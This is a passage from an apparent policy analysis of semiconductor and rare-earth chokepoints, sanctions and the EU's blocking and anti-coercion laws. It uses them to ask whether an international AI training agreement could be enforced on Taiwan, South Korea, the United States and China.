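| Ban on fuel or chemicals | Factories, and with fuel much else | Taiwan's 23 million people, then chip buyers everywhere |
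| Refusal of arms or protection | No chips, unless China attacked | Taiwan's armed forces |
| Ban on supplying one named customer | Chips for that customer | The customer |

The sanctions that would hurt Taiwan's economy most would also cut off the sanctioning state's own supply of chips. Bloomberg estimates that Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales without Taiwan's factories. Personal computer makers would lose less, 30% to 40% of revenue, because Intel supplies most of their processors. No government would accept such losses to sanction Taiwan over 50,000 unregistered processors.

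A ban on selling new chipmaking machines to Taiwan would be easier for the sender to bear. Existing factories would keep supplying chips, while TSMC's lead over Samsung and Intel would start to shrink. The sender could reverse the ban before its own companies ran short. But TSMC is one of the machine makers' most important customers, so they would lobby against the ban.

Withholding protection would cost the sender almost nothing at first, so it might look like the most credible threat, but it is also the most dangerous. If it encouraged China to attack, the sender would lose the chips and might face a war that Bloomberg estimates would cost almost a tenth of world GDP. A sensible American government would probably keep the threat vague, and Taiwan might still give way.

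Even a small chance of a large penalty may be enough to make TSMC comply. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost $40.2 billion, according to *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026). If an unregistered order were worth $4 billion and a sanction would cost TSMC three months' revenue, the company would have reason to comply if it saw more than a one-in-ten chance of the sanction. The government would have even more to lose, because it would also be risking the alliance.

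Nearly all these threats depend on Washington. A coalition without the United States could ask the Netherlands and Japan to withhold chipmaking machines, but Washington also has leverage over ASML and could press the Dutch to keep selling. It would have a strong reason to do that if Taiwan's breach was supplying an American developer.

### Huawei

The clearest evidence that TSMC would obey comes from 2020. That May, the US Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American equipment. Huawei was then TSMC's second-largest customer, after Apple. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei and stopped deliveries to it in mid-September, when the grace period ended.

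TSMC was already the most important maker of advanced chips, but it could not refuse, because without American machines it could not have served its other customers either.

Dropping Huawei at Washington's request cost TSMC little. Other customers soon took up the capacity that Huawei had used, and TSMC's revenue grew by about a quarter that year. A limit on the total number of AI chips TSMC could make would hurt it far more than losing one buyer, so the Huawei case is weak evidence that Taiwan would accept such a limit.

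Some chips also got through the cutoff. In 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip in one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese company that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. An inspector enforcing an AI agreement would face the same difficulty, because even a manufacturer willing to comply may not know whom its customers supply.

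### South Africa

Taiwan has tried once to use its chip exports as leverage. In 2025, South Africa wanted to downgrade Taiwan's representative office and move it from Pretoria, the capital, to Johannesburg. On September 23, Taiwan announced that exporters would need approval to ship most chips to South Africa. This was the first time Taiwan had used its chip industry against a close partner of China, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025).

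Two days later, Taiwan suspended the plan. Its foreign ministry said South Africa had asked for negotiations, according to BusinessTech. *Taiwan hits pause on South African restrictions* (2025) interpreted the reversal as a sign that Taiwan was uncomfortable using such restrictions as a weapon.

Taiwan's planned export controls on South Africa were due to start in late November, according to Crest Africa's *Taiwan Halts Planned Semiconductor Export Restrictions on South Africa*. Taiwan halted them first, so they never stopped a shipment. The 47 products on the list included diodes (O'Kane (2025), in *Taiwan pauses proposed South Africa export controls*), which are simple components that many countries make. African Business' *Taiwan u-turns on chip export controls to South Africa* (2025) reports that Taiwan "briefly imposed" restrictions on advanced chips, but both parts of that description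 are doubtful.

This could count as a modest success, since South Africa asked for talks before the controls began. That November, Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said chip controls were still among the options being assessed (Bloomberg, *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs*, 2025). But if Taiwan hesitated to restrict diodes to South Africa, it would be far more reluctant to withhold AI processors from the United States, which, unlike South Africa, arms Taiwan and supplies it with chipmaking machines.

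### How far production has moved abroad

TSMC is building a second center of production in Arizona. On December 4, 2026, President Trump put the investment there at $365 billion, but the company says the total is still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce expects the money to pay for 12 factories and packaging plants, according to its *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

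Only one of the factories was making chips in volume by then. The dates in the table come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

| Arizona site | Process | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| First factory | 4 nm class | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Second factory | 3 nm | Machines due from late 2026, volume production in the second half of 2027 |
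| Third factory | 2 nm and the newer A16 | Machines due in September 2027, volume production by 2030 |
| Fourth factory | Not given | Site preparation had begun by July 2026 |
| Fifth factory | Not given | Construction began in December 2026, with no production date |
| First advanced packaging plant | Not applicable | Early construction began in 2026 |

The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* reports that yields, the share of chips that work, are "comparable" at TSMC's first Arizona factory and its plants in Taiwan. The factory uses the same 4-nanometer class of process as Nvidia's H100, so it can make processors suitable for large training runs. But until TSMC's packaging plant opens, the factory's advanced processors may have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging before anyone can use them.

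The plants in Japan and Germany matter less for AI. TSMC's first Japanese factory, in Kumamoto, makes older generations of chips, mainly for cars, cameras and industry. TSMC and its partners have broken ground on a factory in Dresden for similar products. These plants will still reduce the damage from a cutoff of Taiwan's chips. Bloomberg estimates that a cutoff in 2026 would put up to 1.9 million vehicles from three German carmakers at risk, while one in 2030 would threaten only about 1 million, because chip production will have expanded in the United States and Europe.

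Taiwan wants to keep the newest processes at home. According to TechSpot, its legislature amended the Industrial Innovation Act in 2025 to support an "N-1" rule, which keeps overseas plants at least one generation behind those in Taiwan. The rule was likely to have little practical effect, according to heise's *Now official*, because TSMC already introduced each new process in Taiwan first. Officials later adopted a stricter N-2 principle, which requires a two-generation gap.

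Whether TSMC's second Arizona factory will comply with N-2 depends on whether A16 counts as a generation of its own. The factory's 3-nanometer process is formally only one generation behind the 2-nanometer process in Taiwan, but counting A16 would put it two behind (Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*). In December 2026, the science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, told legislators that TSMC would comply because Taiwan would move to 1.4 nanometers in the second half of 2027, just as Arizona started on 3. But TSMC has scheduled volume production of the 1.4-nanometer process for 2028.

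Wu also admitted that N-2 is not written into law. The premier called it a tacit understanding between government and industry, according to 蕃新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026). That leaves Washington plenty of room to push for faster relocation, and the company's planned $265 billion in American factories will give the US government another way to apply pressure.

Moving chip production to the United States would gradually make sanctions on Taiwan less harmful to the American economy, but it will not make Taiwan dispensable soon. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, thinks American production is unlikely to match TSMC's capacity on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026). He has an interest in that conclusion, but the pace of construction in Arizona supports it, with one factory in volume production after six years.

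### South Korea's memory makers

Samsung and SK Hynix are in a similar position, though they have somewhat less control over their part of the supply chain. AI processors need stacks of fast memory beside them, and customers could not easily have replaced the two companies in 2026, when memory was scarce everywhere, as 蘇 notes. But a third major supplier, Micron, is American, so losing South Korea's memory would slow American AI companies badly without cutting off their supply altogether.

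South Korea depends on many of the same foreign machines as Taiwan and on an American security guarantee. But unlike Taiwan, it has a formal defense treaty with the United States and hosts American troops, so a threat to abandon it would be less believable. Its two main chipmakers are more exposed than Taiwan's in another way, because both have large factories in China. Washington can block American equipment from those factories, and Beijing can retaliate against them if Seoul joins sanctions on China. A coalition that wanted to punish South Korea could start by restricting the Chinese factories, which would leave the memory factories in South Korea running.

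## The United States as violator: can allies resist or penalize it?

If any American allies could resist the United States over an AI agreement, they would probably be in Europe. Taiwan and South Korea could hardly do so, because each relies on the United States for protection against a hostile neighbor. European countries rely on American protection too, but the European Union has a market of about 450 million people and two laws meant to counter foreign economic pressure.

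If international inspectors reported that an American company had carried out a forbidden training run, and Washington sanctioned them in response, European banks and software firms would have to decide whether to keep serving the inspectors. European governments would also have to decide whether to penalize the United States for the training run, for example with tariffs or export bans. Refusing to obey American sanctions should be easier than imposing new ones, since Europeans would only have to carry on as before, but even that has proved difficult.

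### The blocking statute

A country's sanctions normally bind its own citizens and companies. Extraterritorial sanctions also apply to people and firms abroad. The United States often enforces them with secondary sanctions, which penalize foreigners for dealing with the original target. A German company that sells pumps to Iran may break no German law, but it could lose its American customers and its access to dollars.

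The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex. It has four main effects:

- EU residents and companies must not comply with the listed laws, either directly or through a subsidiary.
- European courts must not enforce foreign rulings based on those laws.
- Anyone who suffers a loss because of the laws can recover damages and legal costs from whoever caused it, if necessary by having a court seize that party's assets in the EU.
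- Companies must tell the European Commission within 30 days if the laws affect their interests.

Al-Haq (2025), a Palestinian human rights group, explains that rules introduced in 2018 let companies request an exemption allowing them to comply, fully or partly, if refusing would seriously damage their interests or the EU's.

The right to damages is hard to enforce against the United States itself. If Washington caused a European bank's losses by cutting it off from the dollar, a European court would normally still have to respect the American government's immunity. A more realistic defendant is another European company that broke a contract to comply with American sanctions.

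Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, sued Telekom Deutschland under the EU's ban on complying with certain US sanctions after the company canceled the phone and internet contracts of the bank's German branch in 2018. The bank had always paid its bills on time, but Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the ban applies even if no American official has ordered a company to comply. If the evidence suggests that a company canceled a contract to comply with the sanctions, the company has to prove it had another reason. But the court also told German judges to consider how much Telekom stood to lose if they forced it to keep the contracts.

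Each member state sets its own penalties for breaking the statute. In Germany, the maximum fine is €500,000, far less than a large company could lose in the United States.

### Iran after 2018

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran had limited its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. He restored the American sanctions, including those on foreign companies. European governments wanted to keep the deal, so on August 7, the day the first sanctions returned, the EU added them to the statute's annex.

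European companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total had spent less than €40 million on a large Iranian gas project, but it had more than $10 billion invested in the United States. American banks took part in over 90% of its financing, and Americans owned more than 30% of its shares. Total pulled out after failing to get a waiver from the US government. Siemens, Daimler and the shipping company Maersk also stopped or cut back their business in Iran. In November 2018, SWIFT, which operates under Belgian law, disconnected several Iranian banks from its messaging system. The EU's trade with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019.

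In January 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up a company called INSTEX to let European firms trade with Iran without bank transfers between Europe and Iran. Suppose a French firm sold €1 million of medicine to a hospital in Tehran, while an Iranian farmer sold €1 million of pistachios to a German importer. INSTEX and an Iranian counterpart would match the payments, so that the German importer paid the French firm and the hospital paid the farmer.

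INSTEX completed one transaction, an export of medical goods worth about €500,000 in March 2020. Its owners closed it in 2023 and blamed Iran for obstructing it. But it also needed European purchases from Iran to balance European sales, and European refiners had stopped buying Iranian oil, by far the largest import. INSTEX concentrated on food and medicine, which American sanctions already exempted, so its record doesn't show whether Europe could protect trade that Washington had banned.

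### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which prosecutes individuals for crimes such as genocide, is a closer parallel to a body that enforces an AI agreement. It can try Americans for crimes committed in a member country, even though the United States has not joined the court. *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that Washington objects to any international body judging a state's conduct without that state's consent. AI inspectors would have a stronger legal position than the ICC if the United States had signed the AI agreement, though it could still withdraw.

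In February 2025 Trump authorized sanctions on International Criminal Court officials. That June, the United States sanctioned four judges, two over the arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and two over a case about possible American war crimes in Afghanistan. Belgium and Slovenia urged the EU to use the blocking statute, but the Commission did not, according to Gulf Today's *EU urged to activate laws to block US sanctions against ICC judges* (2025). Cuomo (2026), in *The Commission supports the International Criminal Court, but does not specify how*, reports that the Commission was still assessing its options almost a year later.

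The sanctions soon disrupted the judges' daily lives. A Canadian judge said her credit cards had stopped working and Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, no longer responded to her (Rubenfeld and Coyle, 2026, *EU court ruling may limit reach of US sanctions*). The court also had to replace American office software with a European alternative. CCBE (2026), which represents Europe's bar associations, complains of "overcompliance" by European firms that denied services to sanctioned officials although no law required them to.

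The blocking statute could reduce overcompliance, but it could not make Visa or Amazon's American parent company break American law. European courts may be able to protect access to some services even without the statute. In June 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a bank cannot automatically refuse someone a basic payment account just because a foreign government has sanctioned them, though a sanctioned judge with a European account may still have no working card.

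On October 9, 2026, the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." Washington allowed six months to wind down many existing dealings with the court. James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher quoted in the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), warns that Washington could withdraw its exemptions sooner and that companies are probably already cutting ties. He cites a court official's estimate that more than 90% of the court's work in early 2025 depended directly or indirectly on American companies.

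To use the blocking statute, the Commission would have to add the American sanctions on the court to the statute's annex. Several member states raised the idea within days, according to Europa Press' *Varios países de la UE piden recurrir a un mecanismo europeo* (2026). In *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026), Reboul urges the Commission to act before the American exemption ends. The Coalition for the ICC says in its *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) that the risk of secondary sanctions already discourages civil society groups from working with the court. On November 25, the European Parliament voted 438 to 168 for a non-binding resolution calling for immediate use of the statute, according to Votemap's *The EU’s Strategy for the Protection of International Justice*.

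Sexton doubts the statute would work, because most companies would rather pay a European fine than lose access to the American financial system. He suggests that the Dutch government guarantee protection for companies that keep serving the ICC. EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* reports that Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called the statute a last resort in November and said the EU should use the remaining months to find alternatives.

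As of December 4, 2026, the Commission had still not activated the statute. Justice Commissioner Michael McGrath said that day that the Commission was ready to take any measure needed to protect the court's work, but he would not say whether that included the statute, according to Anadolu's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. One of the American exemptions ends on April 7, 2027. In 2018, adding sanctions to the annex took about two months because Parliament and the member states had time to object. On the same schedule, the Commission would have to act by early February to finish before that exemption ends.

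The Iranian experience supports Sexton's doubts about the statute, but the court is much easier to protect than a whole country's trade. The court needs a few banks, insurers and software suppliers, and governments could choose ones with little or no American business. China did something similar with the Bank of Kunlun, which kept handling payments for Iran after the United States cut the bank off from American banks in 2012. An AI inspection agency could avoid much of the court's trouble by choosing such suppliers before any dispute began.

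### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The blocking statute only helps Europeans refuse to comply. The EU can retaliate with the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023. The Commission proposed it after China blocked Lithuanian goods in 2021 because Lithuania had let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name. The law applies when a foreign government uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to change a decision that belongs to the EU or one of its members.

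| Step | Who acts | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examine whether the foreign measure is coercion | Commission | Four months |
| Formally declare it coercion | Member states in the Council, by qualified majority | Eight to ten weeks |
| Ask the foreign government to stop, and negotiate | Commission | No separate limit |
| Decide whether to retaliate, and how | Commission, with a committee of member states | Six months after the declaration |

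A qualified majority is at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No single country can veto the decision, but a few large ones can block it. Germany and Italy together have almost a third of the population, so they would need only two more members of moderate size, such as Austria and Hungary, to block it.

The Commission could then restrict American goods, services and investment, limit exports to the United States, or exclude American firms from government contracts. It could also suspend some protection for patents and other intellectual property. These powers would let Europe target cloud and AI companies, which tariffs on goods mostly do not affect.

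The steps in the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument take about a year if each runs to its usual limit, which is longer than a forbidden training run might take. The Commission could move faster, but the instrument covers only coercion, and a secret training run would break an AI agreement without pressuring Europe to do anything. The instrument would apply if Washington threatened tariffs to stop Europe from responding to the breach. To punish the breach itself, the EU could use ordinary sanctions, like those it imposed on Russia, but these need the agreement of all 27 members.

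### The Greenland tariff threat

On January 17, 2026, Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs because they opposed an American takeover of Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. Six of them were EU members that had sent troops to the island. The tariffs would start at 10% on February 1 and rise to 25% on June 1. *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called the threat a clear case of economic coercion and urged the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument.

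The EU already had a package of tariffs covering American goods usually valued at €93 billion (Bruegel's figure is €95 billion). It adopted the package in July 2025 and suspended it after reaching a trade deal with Trump. The surcharges ranged from 10% to 30%, so they would have cost between €9.3 billion and €27.9 billion a year if trade had stayed the same. The package excluded products for which Europe depends on the United States.

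The suspension was due to end on February 7, and unless the Commission proposed extending it, the tariffs would take effect without another vote. That made the threat more credible than one that still needed a majority. The European Parliament also delayed its approval of tariff cuts promised to the United States in the trade deal.

Member states disagreed about going further. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz was more cautious and pointed out that American tariffs affected France and Germany differently. Italian Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni called the threat a mistake but emphasized dialogue.

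Trump dropped the tariffs on January 21, before EU leaders held their emergency meeting. He had just met Mark Rutte, the head of NATO, and said they had agreed on the framework of a future deal over Greenland.

One explanation is that the threat of retaliation worked. Europe had a list of targets and a date for hitting them, and Trump withdrew his threat before that date. The EU looked more willing to retaliate in January than it had in 2025, when it backed down and got a trade deal that kept high American tariffs.

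But Trump had other reasons to retreat. American shares fell by about 2% on January 20, and government bond prices fell too. Members of his party opposed pressuring Denmark, and the Supreme Court was about to rule on whether many of his tariffs were legal. The talks with Rutte also let him claim he had gained something.

These explanations overlap, because investors may have feared Europe's retaliation package as well as the American tariffs, but the markets probably mattered more. Trump's tariff pause of April 2025 also followed a market fall, and it spared even countries that had not retaliated, while retaliation did not protect Canada. The European case is therefore weak evidence that the package would have worked in a calm market.

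Trump also gave up very little by dropping a tariff that had not taken effect, and he could go on negotiating over Greenland. An American government that stopped a frontier training run would lose the model it was trying to build, so Europe would need a much stronger threat to make it stop.

### What allies could withhold

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists the main goods that the American technology industry buys from Europe, Japan and South Korea, including lithography machines and optics, measuring equipment, wafers, chemicals and memory. Brookings advises these countries against using the goods as weapons, because doing so could start the confrontation they want to avoid. If they did so anyway, the effects would come much faster for some goods than for others.

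| What allies could withhold | Main suppliers | When American AI developers would feel it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines and optics | Netherlands, Germany | After years, as new factories fell behind | ASML needs American parts and licenses |
| Wafers and chipmaking chemicals | Japan | Within months, as stocks ran out | Most go to factories in Taiwan and South Korea |
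| High-bandwidth memory for AI processors | South Korea | Within months | Micron, an American firm, also makes it |
| Government contracts and other market access | EU, Japan, South Korea and others | As contracts ended or bans took effect | European and Asian users would have to replace the services |

An embargo on the United States alone would miss most of the AI supply chain. If Japan stopped selling chemicals to American factories, Intel and TSMC's plant in Arizona would suffer, but Nvidia could still get chips from Taiwan. To stop those shipments, Japan would have to cut off the Taiwanese factories or persuade Taiwan to refuse American orders. Either step would also deprive Japanese and European companies of chips.

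Withholding South Korean memory chips would have the fastest effect on AI, but Seoul would risk its defense treaty with the United States over a training run that might be no more dangerous to South Korea than to other countries.

Restricting market access would be slower, but European governments could do it without Taiwan's help. They could start by restricting new public contracts, and leave existing cloud services in place while hospitals and ministries found replacements. American AI companies would lose sales and might lobby Washington in response, but a government that saw the model as vital to national security could easily ignore them.

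### What the United States could withhold in return

The United States could counter much faster. In June 2026, according to Brookings, an American export-control directive required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

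The suspension cut off citizens of allied countries, although their governments had broken no AI agreement. But it also cut off everyone else, including Americans, and lost Anthropic business. A directive against particular countries would be easier to carry out, since a company can usually tell which country a customer's account is in. Washington could then cut off Germany, for example, without cutting off Americans.

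Cloud services could stop almost as quickly, and losing them would disrupt more. A company that loses an AI model may be able to switch to a Chinese or European model, though perhaps a weaker one. If it loses its cloud provider, it may also lose its records, its payment systems and the computers it would need to run a replacement model. Such a cutoff would also badly hurt American cloud companies, because foreign customers would no longer trust them with important work.

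A halt to chip exports would take longer to hurt, because it would mainly stop new projects. Noetra, a Japanese venture developing AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. The French developer Mistral increasingly depends on Nvidia's hardware. Neither could soon replace Nvidia's chips with equally good European or Japanese ones.

According to Brookings, Washington might react even to a joint effort by these countries to become less dependent. It could attach conditions to chip licenses, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use its security relationships to discourage countries from joining. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would tell countries that membership in Pax Silica, an American-led supply chain initiative, is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The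 letter was apparently aimed mainly at a Chinese AI organization, and Reuters could not determine whether Washington would send it. But the wording could also cover an allied group that prepared penalties against the United States.

The allies' greatest weakness is probably their dependence on the United States for security. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to pressure its government. European countries would have to consider the risk of a similar cutoff, or of doubts about whether Washington would defend them, before restricting American AI companies.

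Bruegel argued during the Greenland dispute that Europe should accept some of this risk, because Europe was better able to help Ukraine than it had been a year earlier and abandoning Ukraine would also harm American interests. It also thought a threat to a member's territory justified risks that a trade dispute did not. To take similar risks over a forbidden American training run, European governments would have to consider it about as serious as a territorial threat. Those that doubted the danger would have good reason to let others impose the penalties.

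## How long chokepoint leverage lasts

Customers who depend on a chokepoint start looking for alternatives as soon as a cutoff begins, and sometimes before. In the first weeks they use up their stocks. Over the next months, traders reroute goods through third countries, as they did with Chinese antimony, and engineers redesign products to need less of the missing input. New refineries and factories take years to build. Developing a technology that makes the input unnecessary usually takes even longer, and may not succeed.

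### Estimating the harm

A rough estimate of the harm in any month is

L × (1 − r)

where L is what buyers would lose that month if they replaced none of the missing supply, and r is the share they have replaced, counting what they take from stocks.

Suppose China retaliated against a coalition's sanctions by cutting off a refined metal, and L was $10 billion. The replacement shares in the table are invented.

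| Time since the cutoff | Main replacement | Share replaced (r) | Harm per month | Harm over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–2 | Stocks | 100% | $0 | $0 |
| Months 3–6 | Rerouting | 20% | $8 billion | $32 billion |
| Months 7–24 | Rerouting and redesign | 50% | $5 billion | $90 billion |
| Years 3–5 | New plants as well | 80% | $2 billion | $72 billion |

The harm peaks between the third and sixth months, when the stocks are gone and little else has replaced them. A one-year stockpile would reduce the total harm over five years from $194 billion to $132 billion. It would also leave the coalition unharmed for the first year, which is longer than many training runs. The IEA estimates that a one-year stockpile of magnet rare earths for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of around $200 million.

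Real harm would probably fall faster than this as r rises, because buyers would send the first replacement tons to the factories that needed them most.

Cutting off sales of chipmaking machines does its damage later, because a chipmaker's existing machines keep working. Suppose a company has 100 lithography machines and plans to buy 20 more each year. A foreign government stops the sales, and a domestic supplier spends five years developing a substitute, then delivers 20 machines a year from the sixth year.

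| End of year | Machines planned | Machines in place | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 17% |
| 3 | 160 | 100 | 38% |
| 5 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 300 | 200 | 33% |

Here L grows every year because the missed deliveries add up. The company is still 100 machines short in the tenth year, long after it has found a new supplier. Buying 40 extra machines before the cutoff would have kept it on schedule for two years. Withdrawing spare parts and repair engineers would hurt the company sooner.

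### Japan after 2010

Japan has been trying to escape its dependence on Chinese rare earths since the stoppage of 2010. Terazawa, a trade ministry official, put together a package worth a little over $1 billion, according to Khaleej Times. He recalled that critics thought he was asking for far too much. According to *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026), the state agency JOGMEC put $250 million into Lynas in 2011, an Australian company that mines rare earths at home and refines them in Malaysia. Japan also worked with manufacturers to reduce their use of rare earths, and the IEA reports that the country's total demand fell 30% below the 2010 level.

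Gholz and Hughes found that the 2010 stoppage did Japan little economic harm, which they attribute to market adjustments. Some exporters got around China's quotas, some manufacturers found they could manage with less, and mining companies elsewhere already had projects under way. But these adjustments took months or years, and Japan released the Chinese captain within days. A government can give in because it fears a shortage, before anyone knows how bad the shortage would be.

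Estimates of Japan's remaining dependence on Chinese rare earths conflict. A summary by AllMind AI describes a fall from over 90% to below 60%. Maekawa and Inajima use Japanese customs figures in *Japan leans more on China for rare earths despite lower imports* and get about 76% for January 2026, about three percentage points higher than a year earlier. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China's latest rare earth export restrictions* gives 80% for rare earths but only a third for imported magnets.

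The customs figures are better evidence than the summary, although imports vary a lot from month to month. If the figures are typical, Japan has reduced its dependence much less than the usual success story suggests. The overall share also does not show the hardest part of the problem, which is that Japan still relies on China for high-purity dysprosium and terbium.

China's 2026 restrictions showed how exposed Japan still was. Chinese rare earth exports to Japan were 88% lower in March and 82% lower in April than a year earlier (Dai 2026, *China's Rare Earth Exports Stall, Japan Scrambles for Alternatives*). Yet Prime Minister Takaichi refused to retract her remark about Taiwan, whereas the 2010 government had given way almost at once. Japan's stockpiles and new suppliers may have made refusing easier, though a retraction would also have been hard to defend at home.

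### Rare earths outside China

Other governments have begun to copy Japan's approach with more money. New refineries need help because they cost more to build and run than Chinese ones. The IEA estimates that a mineral refinery outside the dominant country costs 20% to more than 150% more to build and, on average, about 50% more to operate. If China resumed cheap exports after a dispute, such a plant could lose its customers.

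A price guarantee protects MP Materials, which runs the only American rare earth mine. In July 2025 the US Defense Department promised the company at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for its neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in magnets. If the market price fell to $70, the government would make up the other $40. The department also bought $400 million of the company's shares and agreed to take all the magnets from the company's planned second factory for ten years, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. Lynas has the same minimum price in its supply agreement with Japan.

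The United States has also added $2 billion to its defense stockpile and started Project Vault, a reserve for civilian industry. The European Union is preparing a pilot stockpile.

Total US spending is unclear. CSIS counts more than $7.3 billion in committed capital, while Sanderson counts almost $3 billion in equity, loans and grants to rare earth companies in 2025 and 2026. CSIS looked at five departments and agencies, and some of the projects it describes have only nonbinding letters of intent.

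Rare earth production outside China is growing from a low base. The Mountain Pass mine in California produced 8,900 tons of rare earth compounds and metals in 2025, the most in decades but only a third of what the United States used. China supplied 71% of US imports. In May 2025 Lynas became the first company outside China to produce dysprosium oxide in commercial quantities. Griffin (2026) reports in *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* that MP Materials expected to ship its first approved magnets to General Motors before the end of 2026 and to begin commercial-scale production of two heavy rare earths.

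The IEA's forecast for 2035 compares demand outside China with what existing sites outside China could produce, including their planned expansions. The comparison shows which supply chain stages are furthest from meeting that demand.

| Stage | Share of demand outside China that existing sites could meet in 2035 | Further growth needed to meet all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | About 50% | Twofold |
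| Refining | 25% | Fourfold |
| Magnets | Well below 20% | Sixfold |

Entirely new projects would narrow these gaps but not close them. The IEA estimates that full independence would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, and buyers would wait several years for some of the equipment.

Sanderson cites a much more hopeful figure from John Ormerod, an American magnet expert. Companies have announced, planned or begun up to 50,000 tonnes of annual magnet capacity in the United States, which could be ready by 2030. That is many times what the country imports directly. But Ormerod's figure includes factories that are only planned, and factories cannot make the magnets that are hardest to replace without dysprosium. Industrial Info Resources' *Slow Market for U.S. Rare-Earth Magnets Sends Players Abroad* also suggests that some of the planned factories will struggle to find buyers.

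China could lose much of its leverage well before any other country becomes independent of its supply. The IEA expects the leading country's share of rare earth refining to fall from 85% in 2025 to 70% by 2035 if projects open on time. Suppose a country's imports matched those shares and its manufacturers found it hard to switch suppliers. Under the formula in the section on chokepoints, a complete cutoff would multiply its costs by 6.7 at the 2025 share and by 3.3 at the 2035 share, so the planned refineries would halve its costs after a cutoff.

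Beijing can slow the shift to other suppliers. Sanderson argues that China's April 2025 export controls were more selective than they looked, because exports of finished magnets soon recovered while foreign magnet makers still had trouble getting the heavy rare earths they needed. Chinese magnet exporters also get a tax rebate that gives them a 13% cost advantage. Foreign carmakers can buy Chinese magnets again, but the controls and the rebate make it harder for foreign magnet factories to compete.

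### What China can make after four years of chip controls

The broad US controls on chips and chipmaking equipment date from October 2022. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants tighter controls, described China's position in the first half of 2026.

| Product | China's position, according to the committee |
|---|---|
| 7-nanometer chips | In production on older ASML machines that Chinese factories have upgraded |
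| 5-nanometer chips | Not at scale |
| AI processors | Huawei's best is comparable to Nvidia's older H100; no more than about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | No mass production |
| Design software | Still dependent on Western suppliers, though Chinese alternatives exist |
| Chipmaking machines | Behind foreign leaders in most categories |

The committee also states that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had yet to make "advanced logic chips" in volume. This seems inconsistent with the committee's account of 7-nanometer production, unless "advanced" means a generation newer than 7-nanometer.

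Chinese companies prepared for tighter controls by buying machines while they could. China's share of ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet machines rose to 70% in 2024, and the country spent $38 billion that year on products and services from foreign equipment companies. Like the 40 extra machines in the example above, these purchases will delay the effect of any later cutoff.

Natalucci and Rebucci cite unnamed analysts who estimate that China is 5 to 10 years from having its own extreme ultraviolet machines or design software, so the estimate is hard to check. The committee's evidence is consistent with it but does not include a date. The committee also has a reason to stress China's dependence, because it argues for tighter controls on the grounds that they would work.

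China can train a powerful model without making its own version of every Western machine. It can use larger numbers of older chips, accept higher costs and write more efficient software. Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded in *Rocks vs. Chips* that American controls had delayed Chinese AI but not stopped it. The controls may therefore lose much of their effect on Chinese AI well before China can make the machines.

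In late 2026, Chinese developers such as Moonshot still needed computing power abroad and expected long delays without it. Their need for licensed American chips is harder to judge. The committee cited reports that more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200 processors could reach Chinese companies, at least twice Huawei's estimated output for 2025, but by November Treasury Secretary Bessent described a shortage of orders.

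### Pax Silica

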